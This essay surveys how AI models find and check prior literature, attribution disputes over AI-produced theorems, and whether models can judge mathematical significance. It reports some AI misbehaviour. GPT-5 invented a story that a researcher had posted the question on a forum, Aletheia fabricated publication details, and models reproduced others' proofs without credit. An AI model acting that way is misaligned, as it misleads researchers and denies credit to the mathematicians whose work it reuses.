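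Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report a smaller fault in the output of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematical research agent. Aletheia cited a real but still unpublished manuscript for a real theorem and made up its publication details. Gowers found that GPT-5 rarely invented references. These are individual experiences with models from 2025, and they don't show how often current models make up references or publication details.

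Checking what a cited work says takes more effort. The checker must extract the claim from the citing sentence, find the corresponding theorem in the cited paper, and compare the hypotheses and conclusions. Citing a theorem where its hypotheses fail is a structural error, but detecting it requires both papers, and the cited one may use different notation or be behind a paywall. In the seeded test, SKEPTHICAL found only about half of the citation errors.

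### Recognising a theorem in different words

A checker can look for missing citations by searching for the paper's topic and methods, following the references in the papers it finds, and listing whatever the author has not cited. Detecting that a theorem is already known is harder, because the earlier version may share no distinctive words with the new one.

Problem 515 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's questions is a good example. It concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex variable that have a derivative everywhere. If *f* is entire but not a polynomial, is there a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ? GPT-5 found the answer in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. That paper studies integrals of e^(−*F*), where *F* is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of any circle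 is at most its average around the circle. (*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* gives this inequality the wrong way round.) If *f* is entire, then λ log|*f*| is subharmonic, and

e^(−λ log|*f*|) = |*f*|^(−λ)

The paper's theorem answers the question if its definition of "subharmonic" allows points where *f* is 0 and the logarithm is minus infinity. Confirming this required a careful reading of the paper. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

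A checker therefore has to restate the new theorem in several ways, for instance as a special case of something more general or in the language of a neighbouring field, and search for each version. It must then work out whether the theorem in each promising paper implies the new one, which can require a little mathematics. For example, part of problem 750 asks for a certain infinite graph in which every subgraph on *m* vertices has a set of at least (1/2 − ε)*m* vertices with no edges between them. GPT-5 found a 1982 theorem that provides a graph in which every such subgraph contains a bipartite piece with (1 − ε)*m* vertices. The vertices of a bipartite graph form two sides with no edges inside either, so the larger side has at least (1 − ε)*m*/2 vertices, which is enough. GPT-5 supplied this step unprompted, which an ordinary search engine could not have done.

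### Solutions to problems listed as open

These finds began one evening in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the collection, erdosproblems.com. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, problem 339 seemed to Sawhney too straightforward to still be open. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and the first query returned a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

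Thomas Bloom, who launched this website in 2023, marks a problem as "open" if roughly one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without success, so an "open" problem may already have been solved. Some of the solutions were very hard to find. Problem 1043 asks whether a certain region of the plane, defined by a polynomial, always has a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. Christian Pommerenke answered it in 1961 with an example whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. His answer is a brief remark between two theorems, most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, and even the MathSciNet review of the 1961 paper doesn't mention it.

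People using a model to solve a problem can easily miss an earlier published solution. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to solve problem 333, which they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a model alone. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Erdős published that paper before he posed the question in print. Feng and colleagues explain that the user belonged to their team, and that Aletheia had already found the paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

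Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open. After people removed the wrong answers and the answers to misread questions, 13 remained. Nine of these problems already had published solutions. Aletheia found five of those solutions in the literature, and people found the other four only after Aletheia had produced its own arguments. That left four results that seemed to be new. The team had once counted nine new results, and it lowered the count only because it found earlier solutions in the literature, not because of mistakes in the mathematics. Checking the literature and the intended meaning of each problem was the longest and hardest stage of the project, and formal verification could not help with it.

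So half of the eight results that Aletheia presented as its own solutions were already known. The sample is small, and Aletheia's main task was to solve the problems, not to search for earlier work, but this suggests caution when a search finds nothing. Bloom, Terence Tao and others have posted reports on the website that models could find no existing solution to a given problem. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a report a "soft certificate" that none exists. How reliable the report is depends on how often the same search finds a solution that does exist, and nobody has measured this for ordinary papers.

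One of the four solutions that Aletheia missed shows how different terminology can hide a result. Problem 1089 asks for the smallest number *g* such that any *g* points in *d*-dimensional space have at least *n* different distances between them. Other mathematicians had studied the largest set of points with at most *s* different distances, called an *s*-distance set. If *s* = *n* − 1, then *g* is one more than the size of that largest set. In the plane, for example, three points can all be the same distance apart but four cannot, so any four points have at least two different distances between them. A remark in a 1981 paper on *s*-distance sets had answered Erdős's question, apparently without its authors realising it. *Scientific American* credited Gemini with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues write that their human experts found it. If someone cited their paper for the magazine's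 version, a checker would have to compare the claim with the paper's text to catch the error, because the paper does exist.

Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper while working on the problem, but it repeatedly mentioned the sequel. Feng and colleagues think it probably reproduced the argument from its training data without identifying the source, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". A referee deciding whether the result is new doesn't need to know whether the model copied the argument or rediscovered it, though the difference matters a lot to the people who deserve the credit.

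Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, had a clearer case. They asked GPT-5 how many parity checks an error-correcting code needs if it must avoid a certain family of patterns, one for each group of vertices in a graph with *n* vertices. It first answered that the number was about *n*, and supported this with an invented story that one of them had asked the question on an online forum and received that answer. When they challenged another of its arguments, it produced an elegant proof that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. They found a construction that needs no more than that, which gave them an exact answer. Then they learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. When somebody later asked GPT-5 Pro what was known about the question, it named Alon's paper.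 The stronger model may explain some of the difference, but it probably also helped that the new request was for known results rather than a solution. Authors who use a model to find a proof should therefore run a separate search for the result afterwards.

Specialists can also forget what is already public. The organisers of First Proof tested their problems on language models to check that no answers were available. But one contributor, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website, which the Wayback Machine had preserved.

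### The dispute over the non-sofic group

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 included the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. Mathematicians had looked for a non-sofic group for more than 25 years. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

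Specialists in group theory disagreed. The key step relies on a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. Kun's employer, the Rényi Institute (2026), describes how the argument uses them. Kun had shown that if finite graphs approximate a group with property (T), a negligible change splits them into highly connected pieces called expanders. Kun and Thom had shown that if a good approximation uses only one expander, any group that commutes with the property (T) group must have good finite approximations. OpenAI's model found a way to match Kun's separate pieces and extract a single one, so that Kun and Thom's theorem applies. It then used a copy of Thompson's group V as the commuting group, which gives a contradiction because V has no such approximations.

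Fournier-Facio (2026), in *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, judges that the main novelty is the statement of this key step, not its proof. Experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved the statement, but might not have thought of it. There are many other ways to strengthen that paper's theorem, but most would give false or useless statements. Thom called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

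The complaint about attribution mainly concerned the announcement. According to a statement by the Rényi Institute on 4 August, OpenAI's manuscript named both earlier results as its principal inputs. This was before the manuscript update of 6 August that *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) lists in its references. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI withdrew the "no progress" claim on 3 August. Kun's paper had appeared slightly more than ten years before the announcement, so whether the claim was wrong depends mainly on whether the 2019 paper counts as progress "on the main result". A checker could have found both papers and compared their dates, but deciding that the 2019 paper was progress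 took people who understood the problem.

A more serious complaint concerned another of the ten results, the sphere-packing proof. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told *Scientific American* that the proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. Miller called this misconduct and thought it deliberate. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. Guruswami and Gopalan's experience shows that a model can reproduce someone's argument without its users knowing, so missing credit alone doesn't establish intent. People who publish such a proof therefore have to search for its sources before posting it.

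Human authors leave out references too. After Fournier-Facio posted the first version of his note, Goulnara Arzhantseva and Marcin Kotowski pointed out missing citations, and Benjamin Steinberg told him where a connection used in OpenAI's proof had first appeared. He thanked them, added the references, and remarked that this process needs a named author whom readers can contact. OpenAI's paper had neither a named author nor an address.

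Nobody in this dispute found an earlier non-sofic group. In October 2026, Sandhu and Thom credited OpenAI with the first proof that a non-sofic group exists (*An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*).

### When a result counts as new

Tao complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, that announcements of AI results often don't disclose "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe this contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature. Towards the other end, it combines known results and techniques in a way that can be legitimate research. The cases below roughly follow this order.

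| Result | What already existed | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for codes | Alon's proof of the same bound | Nothing |
| Problem 750, in part | A theorem about bipartite subgraphs | A one-line deduction |
| Problem 652 | Results that imply the answer almost immediately | The reduction to those results |
| Problems 401, 728 and 729 | Similar arguments by Carl Pomerance | An adaptation of them |
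| Non-sofic group | Theorems of Kun and of Kun and Thom | A new statement linking them, and a group to apply it to |
| Unit distance conjecture | Tools from algebraic number theory | Their first successful use on this problem |

People differ on when a result counts as new. Feng and colleagues counted the solution to problem 652 as new, while *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* treats the partial answer to problem 750 as a find in the literature, although in both cases the model made a short deduction from a published theorem. Either decision is reasonable. Both answers are new if the test is whether anyone had written them down, but a specialist who regards an immediate consequence of a theorem as part of the theorem would call them known.

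Even deciding whether two proofs are the same is difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom had GPT-6 Astra attempt some Erdős problems repeatedly, and it disproved one conjecture six times. After a quick look, they thought the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments, but they call the question subtle and subjective. For problem 571, they expect experts will need some time to work out how Astra's proof relates to the substantial existing work.

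Sometimes no single specialist knows enough of the literature to tell whether a result is new. Another of OpenAI's August results continues from where a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Henry Yuen stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that the additional tricks are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other fields, operator theory and functional analysis, and asks anyone who finds the calculations familiar to get in touch. Even Yuen, an expert on the problem, could not say which parts of the solution were new.

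In January 2026 Tao observed that the Erdős problems AI had solved without human help mostly had short solutions using standard techniques. For many of them, he noted, someone later found a very similar earlier result. Astra's later solutions to famous problems don't fit this pattern, so a referee can no longer assume that a result found by a model alone is probably already known.

### Which checks can be handed over

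A journal can now rely on a program to check whether cited works exist. The question has a definite answer, and an editor only needs to look at the references the program can't match. Authors can resolve most of those by supplying a copy of the work.

Checking what the references say can be only partly automated. A program can put each citing sentence beside the theorem it relies on, which saves the referee the search. Even if the program reports no problems, a person should still read any cited theorem that the main proof depends on, including the definitions it uses.

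A program can also suggest missing references, preferably before submission, when adding them delays no one. Tao expects that journals could automatically flag papers with missing attribution, as they now do for plagiarism, but doesn't believe human referees can be removed. A list of similar papers doesn't establish which ones supplied an idea, and someone who knows how the subject developed has to judge whether an author has given enough credit. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics from June 2026, asks authors who cannot trace their sources satisfactorily to say so in the paper.

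If a program searching the literature finds an earlier theorem and shows how it implies the new one, a referee can often confirm this in minutes, as with problem 750. If the program finds nothing, the result may still be known, and a specialist has to judge whether the theorem, or something that obviously implies it, is already familiar under another name. When a proof borrows its main tools from another field, the editor should also ask someone from that field.

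## Judging depth, elegance and significance

The mathematician G. H. Hardy pointed out that 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089) are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their own reversals. An error checker would flag 1221, which is one times its own reversal, the kind of edge case that filled MathArena's results. Once the author excludes palindromes and numbers ending in 0, the theorem is true, and a proof assistant could confirm it almost at once. No good research journal would publish it, even if it were new. Hardy used it in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) as an example of a theorem that is not serious, because it leads to nothing else in mathematics.

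### What mathematicians mean by the words

Hardy considered a theorem serious if it connects significant ideas. Referees mean something close to this by significance. A result can matter to other mathematics because people will use it or because its method works on other problems, and some results matter only for their method.

Hardy thought of mathematical ideas as arranged in layers, and called a theorem deep if its proof had to reach a lower layer. Irrational numbers are in a lower layer than whole numbers, so the proof that √2 is irrational is deeper than the proof that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians now use "deep" more loosely, for results that reveal structure or connections that were hard to see before. Even experts can misjudge depth. In 1921 Hardy thought it very unlikely that anyone would prove the prime number theorem without the theory of complex functions, and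 said that such a proof would force mathematicians to rewrite the subject. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found one in 1948, but the subject stayed largely the same.

Elegance belongs to proofs more than to theorems. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Terence Tao describes it as getting a difficult result with very little effort. Gian-Carlo Rota, in *The Phenomenology of Mathematical Beauty* (1997), treated elegance as mainly a matter of presentation, which an author can improve after finding the proof. He distinguished it from beauty, and thought mathematicians call a theorem beautiful when it enlightens them, meaning that they see why it holds and where it fits. By Morley's theorem, for example, if you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the adjacent dividing lines meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Rota found this surprising but not beautiful.

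Tao's essay lists about twenty ways for mathematics to be good but warns against using the list as a checklist. Tao thinks the best work also belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics. The essay's main example is Szemerédi's theorem of 1975, which says that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every finite length. Later proofs used tools from different fields and revealed unexpected connections between those fields. A referee in 1975 could have seen that the theorem was hard, but much of its significance today comes from this later work.

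### How far mathematicians agree

In *Beauty is not simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein studied how mathematicians describe proofs. They asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions, which the researchers named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty was almost unrelated to simplicity, although mathematicians often mention the two together. A program therefore could not judge a proof's elegance by counting its lines.

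Everyone in that study had a different proof in mind, so it could not show whether people agree about the same one. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), Inglis and Aberdein asked a group of mathematicians to rate a single proof and found widespread disagreement on all four dimensions. Samuel Johnson and Stefan Steinerberger found more agreement in *Intuitions about mathematical beauty* (2019), where laypeople judged how similar simple mathematical arguments were to landscape paintings and pieces of piano music. Their answers matched more often than chance would explain. People apparently share some sense of mathematical beauty, but the agreement isn't strong enough to give a referee a reliable score.

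These experiments are about proofs, and we know much less about whether experts agree on significance. Journals collect expert views on it every day through the quick opinions that Greiffenhagen describes, but keep them confidential.

### The evidence that models judge significance badly

The strongest evidence comes from finance. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) used a three-sentence prompt to have GPT-4o referee papers from major finance meetings held in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model scored each paper from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and exposition, and the researchers averaged four separate attempts. They then checked which papers had appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years, and found that 18 of the 276 papers in the analysis had.

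The table shows how the odds of publication change when a score rises by one standard deviation, after adjusting for the paper's length and the number and standing of its authors. A value of 2 means the odds double, and 1 means they don't change. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are calculated from the study's coefficients and z-statistics.

| Score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.00 (1.01 to 3.93) | 1.97 (1.11 to 3.50) |
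| Exposition | 1.95 (1.20 to 3.17) | 1.63 (0.93 to 2.86) |
| Significance | 0.87 (0.53 to 1.42) | 1.48 (0.83 to 2.62) |
| Originality | 0.93 (0.62 to 1.41) | 0.86 (0.56 to 1.34) |

Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but its scores for significance and originality did not. They then gave GPT-4o a well-known guide for referees, which explains that most submissions are correct and that the decision often depends on importance. With the guide, the significance and originality scores still did not predict publication, and the overall score, which had predicted it before, no longer did. They conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important.

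That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With only 18 published papers and seven explanatory variables, the estimates are very imprecise. For GPT-5, the interval for significance overlaps most of the interval for correctness, so the study cannot establish whether the two scores differ in usefulness. GPT-5's significance score may well carry some information that the sample is too small for the test to detect. The researchers also repeated the test on 41 accounting papers, five of which reached a top journal, and originality came fairly close to predicting publication (*z* = 1.62, against 1.94 for exposition).

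The choice of papers also makes significance hard to detect. A committee had already selected all of them for a prestigious meeting, presumably in part because the questions seemed important. If that removed the trivial papers, the remaining differences in importance are small, and a referee who can tell trivial papers from important ones might still fail to predict which important ones a journal will take. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this selection. Originality is hard to judge for a different reason, because GPT-4o had only the paper and what it had learned in training.

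The result still matters for anyone who might ask a chatbot to score a paper out of ten. GPT-4o gave the finance papers an average of 81.9 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so it rated almost all of them as very good. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found similarly generous scores in a much larger study, which compared nine freely downloadable models with the human reviewers of papers that were mostly in computing. The models' average scores were between 7.6 and 9.0 out of 10 and had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the human scores. The models' scores were within about one point of the human scores for papers that people had rated 7 or above, but 4.5 to 6 points too high for those rated 3 or below. The models in both studies are well behind current ones, though GPT-5 scored more strictly than GPT-4o.

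### Judging a criticism and judging a paper

Two other studies from 2026 seem to point the other way, and both used newer models than GPT-5. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays academics well to comment on colleagues' drafts before submission. Those colleagues liked the reviews, and former journal editors said the reviews were among the best they had seen. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, judged which review was better, and former editors of major journals judged a sample.

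The AI reviews were much better than the human ones on every measure. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate. King and Worthington took reasonable precautions against the possibility that one model may simply prefer another's prose. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the claims in each review against the manuscript.

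But the service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard. Their job is to help the author revise. A reviewer can do this very well without considering whether the paper was worth writing, so the study provides little evidence about judging significance.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measures the significance of individual criticisms in peer reviews. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They first judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the correct ones as significant, marginally significant or not significant, and for those with at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. On a composite of the three ratings, a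 reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Reviewers built on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the top-rated human.

In this study, a criticism is "significant" if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, whether or not the paper itself is significant. Suppose an author claims that 8712 is the only four-digit number of Hardy's kind, and a referee replies that 9801 is another. The criticism is highly significant because it refutes the main theorem, but the corrected paper would still be of no mathematical interest. A referee may also find only typos in the proof of a major theorem.

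A machine can also judge the importance of a criticism more easily than the importance of a theorem. A program can check whether a faulty lemma matters by tracing which later results use it, and everything it needs is in the paper. Judging whether the main theorem matters requires information about what people in the field have tried to prove, what they would do with the theorem and what else might give them the same results.

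Even as a comparison of criticisms, the 60.0% figure somewhat overstates how well the AI reviewers did. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, and they made 4.2 on average, whereas the human reviews contained 8.8. People who list everything they notice will include some trivia, which lowers their score per criticism even if the author gets more useful advice. The AI reviewers also had to support each point with quotations, which was an advantage because the scientists were rating evidence. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans did, and they repeatedly exaggerated minor issues. None of the 82 papers was in pure mathematics.

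### Direct tests on mathematics

Very few studies have tested whether models can judge what matters in mathematics, and none seems to compare models with expert referees on research papers. The closest thing to a controlled experiment uses school competition problems. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online and 12 language models to rate how interesting and how difficult various problems were, on scales from 0 to 100.

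The models did rather well at predicting how interesting people found the problems, on average. *R*² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers split the people into two halves and compared their ratings, *R*² was 0.72, so the best models matched the human average about as well as one group of people matched another. However, there were only 18 problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?", which Mishra and colleagues had included to catch careless participants. Any sensible rater would put that problem at the bottom, and with so few problems, one easy case like this can raise the correlation a good deal.

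The models differed from people mainly in how closely their ratings of interest followed their ratings of difficulty. For a typical person, *R*² between the two was 0.47, so a person could easily find a hard problem dull or an easy one delightful. For the models that reason before answering, it was at least 0.9, so their interest ratings added little to their difficulty ratings. If this pattern carries over to research, an automated referee will overrate long technical theorems and underrate short arguments like Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which Hardy thought as fresh and significant as ever.

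People also disagreed with one another much more than a model disagreed with itself. Mishra and colleagues asked most models each question 20 times, and the answers usually varied too little to match the human spread. Mistral 7B, a small and rather weak model, came closest, while GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest from it. It is debatable whether this counts against GPT-5, because twenty answers from one model are more like one person answering twenty times than like twenty people. But a single model's rating doesn't show how much people would disagree. A separate survey asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important various factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, are in making a problem interesting. Their answers on each factor ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models kept giving the same one or two answers.

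Models also had trouble judging problems written by models. People gave these problems average ratings of about 60 out of 100. The model that agreed best with people had a correlation of only 0.34 with their ratings, which could easily have arisen by chance. Mathematicians now receive more and more machine-written theorems, so this result may be more relevant to refereeing than the models' good performance on problems written by people.

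Experiments on research mathematics are looser. Rivin's journal recommendations for topology papers remain untested. Leech and colleagues mention a "top 500" list of open problems in all of mathematics, ranked by AI models, and count 90 of them among the problems that OpenAI said it had solved or partly solved in October. That is impressive if the ranking is sound, but nobody seems to have checked it against one made by mathematicians. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, sorted its own collection of unsolved problems into tiers of significance using the opinions of mathematicians, mainly those on its editorial board, according to its *About FrontierMath*.

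Mathematicians have judged the quality of machine-produced results, but their judgments don't show that a model can recognise elegance. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that experts called the method behind the unit distance counterexample "clever" and "elegant". Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, was less enthusiastic about the typical output. In an August comment under Persiflage (2026), *OpenAI, updated*, Calegari wrote that models could generate a huge number of results fit for a reasonable journal, though not necessarily a good or great one. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the models whose ratings best matched people's were no better than the others at writing interesting problems, so ability at one task is poor evidence of ability at the other.

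### The zero-free strip

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how quickly a correct judgement of significance can go out of date. Both concern the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that lie in the vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on the strip's centre line.

Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge of the strip, and the slivers narrowed higher up. OpenAI's theorem of 6 October rules out zeros with real parts above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and a quarter of the strip is empty. Mathematicians call such a result a quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The theorem means that the standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is off by at most roughly *x*^(7/8).

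Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin", in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the implications "staggering" and said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker result. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a theorem was "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said of one proof in the release that a human who had found it would have won "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

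They were less impressed by the proof's originality. Number theorists had long expected that any such proof would need new concepts, and this one did not. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech described it to *Quanta* as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues rated originality separately from significance, and their entry for originality begins with a quoted "nothing much", followed by a question mark. The paper's stated contribution is a way of making two existing methods work together. An automated referee that averaged its scores for significance and originality would have given this theorem a middling mark, and a journal that followed that mark would have made a serious mistake. Hardy might have rated the proof more generously, since he thought the seriousness of mathematics lay in the connections between ideas.

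Calegari's verdict was the most revealing. Leech and colleagues report that in October he called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" and added that nobody had imagined anyone would prove it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The result did prove to be intermediate, because on 20 November, six and a half weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Two organisations behind Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

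If every zero lies on the centre line, none has a real part above 7/8, so the October theorem now follows from the Riemann hypothesis in one line. The hypothesis also gives a far better estimate of the number of primes up to *x*, with an error of roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10⁸⁰, the October result limits the error to about 10⁷⁰ and the November result to about 10⁴⁰, ignoring smaller factors. The October paper also covers a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, but Alpöge's archive includes a generalisation that probably covers them too. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the October theorem, but a stronger result is now available.

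An earlier result was superseded in the same way. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the centre line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, and said that it did not expect the same techniques to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The share is now known to be 100%, which superseded the August result as a statement about the zeros after about three months.

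The October proof still has the great advantage that people understand it. By 19 October, number theorists, including some whose techniques it uses, had worked through the argument and were starting to see where else it could apply. The November proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but gave up on the result, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Lean has accepted both theorems, so a mathematician has no reason to trust the October one more. But for now, the October paper is the better place to learn why the zeros stay away from the edge of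 the strip.

So the theorem became much less significant as a fact, but its proof kept most of its value as an explanation. The Riemann hypothesis is in the opposite position. In Persiflage (2026), *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari calls the proof "Amazing!" and then tells students that the goal is understanding, not being first to prove something by pressing a button. Calegari also expects many results of similar significance if AI keeps improving at its present rate. In that case, a result that seems unprecedented now may soon look fairly ordinary, and a score that a model learned from older reviews will become outdated.

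### Principle, data or measurement

Some mathematicians would say that a machine cannot judge significance even in principle, because people confer it. Henry Wilton makes this case in *Proofs and Prompts*, where he describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and writes, "The value they have is the value we have given them." Lu and colleagues make a similar point about finance, where significance depends on what people in the field will value.

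This is a good argument against letting machines decide what mathematics is for, but a much weaker argument that they can't predict what mathematicians will value. A foreigner with no vote can still forecast an election, and may do it better than most voters. If significance depends on how a result connects with the rest of mathematics, a model trained on most of the literature even has an advantage over a specialist who knows one corner of it. One such model found the 1984 paper that settled Erdős's question about entire functions by recognising a connection that specialists had mostly missed. The ability to recognise a connection must overlap with the ability to tell whether people will care about it, though the two are not the same.

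Poor measurement explains more of models' apparent weakness at judging significance. A test must compare the model's judgement with a correct answer, and every available standard for significance is doubtful. Publication decisions, for example, are noisy. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. Both times, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. No model could predict such decisions well, however good its judgement. Decisions in mathematics may be more consistent, since referees agreed well at the one mathematics conference that Geist and colleagues examined, but that agreement was on the overall verdict, not on significance.

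Later citations are less arbitrary, but a model's training data may already include evidence of a paper's success. Akella and colleagues found that the models' scores correlated better with citations and similar measures than with the original reviewers' scores. The models may have picked up something that the reviewers missed, but the citation counts covered up to five years after publication, so many of the papers were old enough for their success to be reflected in the training data. A fair test requires papers newer than the model and time for them to collect citations.

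Human opinions are also an unstable standard. After the October release, Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory and found almost all the field's major open problems there. He also noticed some people claiming that the problems solved in their own fields had not been so important after all. A problem may become less interesting once somebody has solved it, but people are not neutral judges when a machine has just solved their favourite problem.

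The shortage of data is also real, but it would be easier to fix. Models learn what mathematicians say in public, and published papers rarely explain why a journal rejected something as correct but dull. Authors always say in their introductions that the result is important. The frank comparisons are in the quick opinions editors receive on both rejected and accepted papers. Without these, a model can rely on reputation instead. Lu and colleagues cite work in economics in which models' ratings of published papers followed the prestige of the journals, and some models rated a paper higher when it carried a famous name. Reputation also influences human reviewers. In a field experiment that Lu and colleagues describe, 65% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when it carried an unknown author's name, compared with 23% when it carried a Nobel laureate's.

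A journal could run a much better test than any of these with material it already has. It would take submissions newer than the model, remove the authors' names, and ask the model which of two papers in the same area is more significant. Comparisons keep the model from scoring every paper 8 out of 10. The journal would then compare the model's answers with quick opinions from several experts on each pair, taking into account how often the experts disagreed with one another. Each opinion would need a date, because an expert's judgment can change within weeks. On 7 October an expert should have placed the zero-free strip above almost anything else in number theory, and by 21 November the same expert could reasonably have called it a corollary with an interesting proof.

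## What happens when passing the machine check becomes the goal

An editor who wants to know whether a theorem matters has to find experts and wait for their opinions. A program can check the proof much sooner. Some mathematicians therefore fear that refereeing will shrink to whatever a program can check. Their argument has four steps:

1. Certifying that a proof is correct becomes cheap.
2. Judging whether the result matters stays expensive, because it takes an expert's time.
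3. Editors with too many submissions start to rely on the cheap certificate.
4. Authors notice, and put their effort into getting the certificate instead of finding good questions and explaining the answers.

The last step is a case of Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure becomes less useful once people work towards it.

### Testing the argument

Certifying correctness already takes little effort for many papers, now that a model can sometimes formalise one in days. Significance may not stay hard to judge either. Models have judged it badly so far, but mostly in weak tests. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that some experts say their students are already working on a program to predict which problems are important. If such a program worked, editors could also screen papers for significance with little effort, and authors could write papers to pass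 that screening too.

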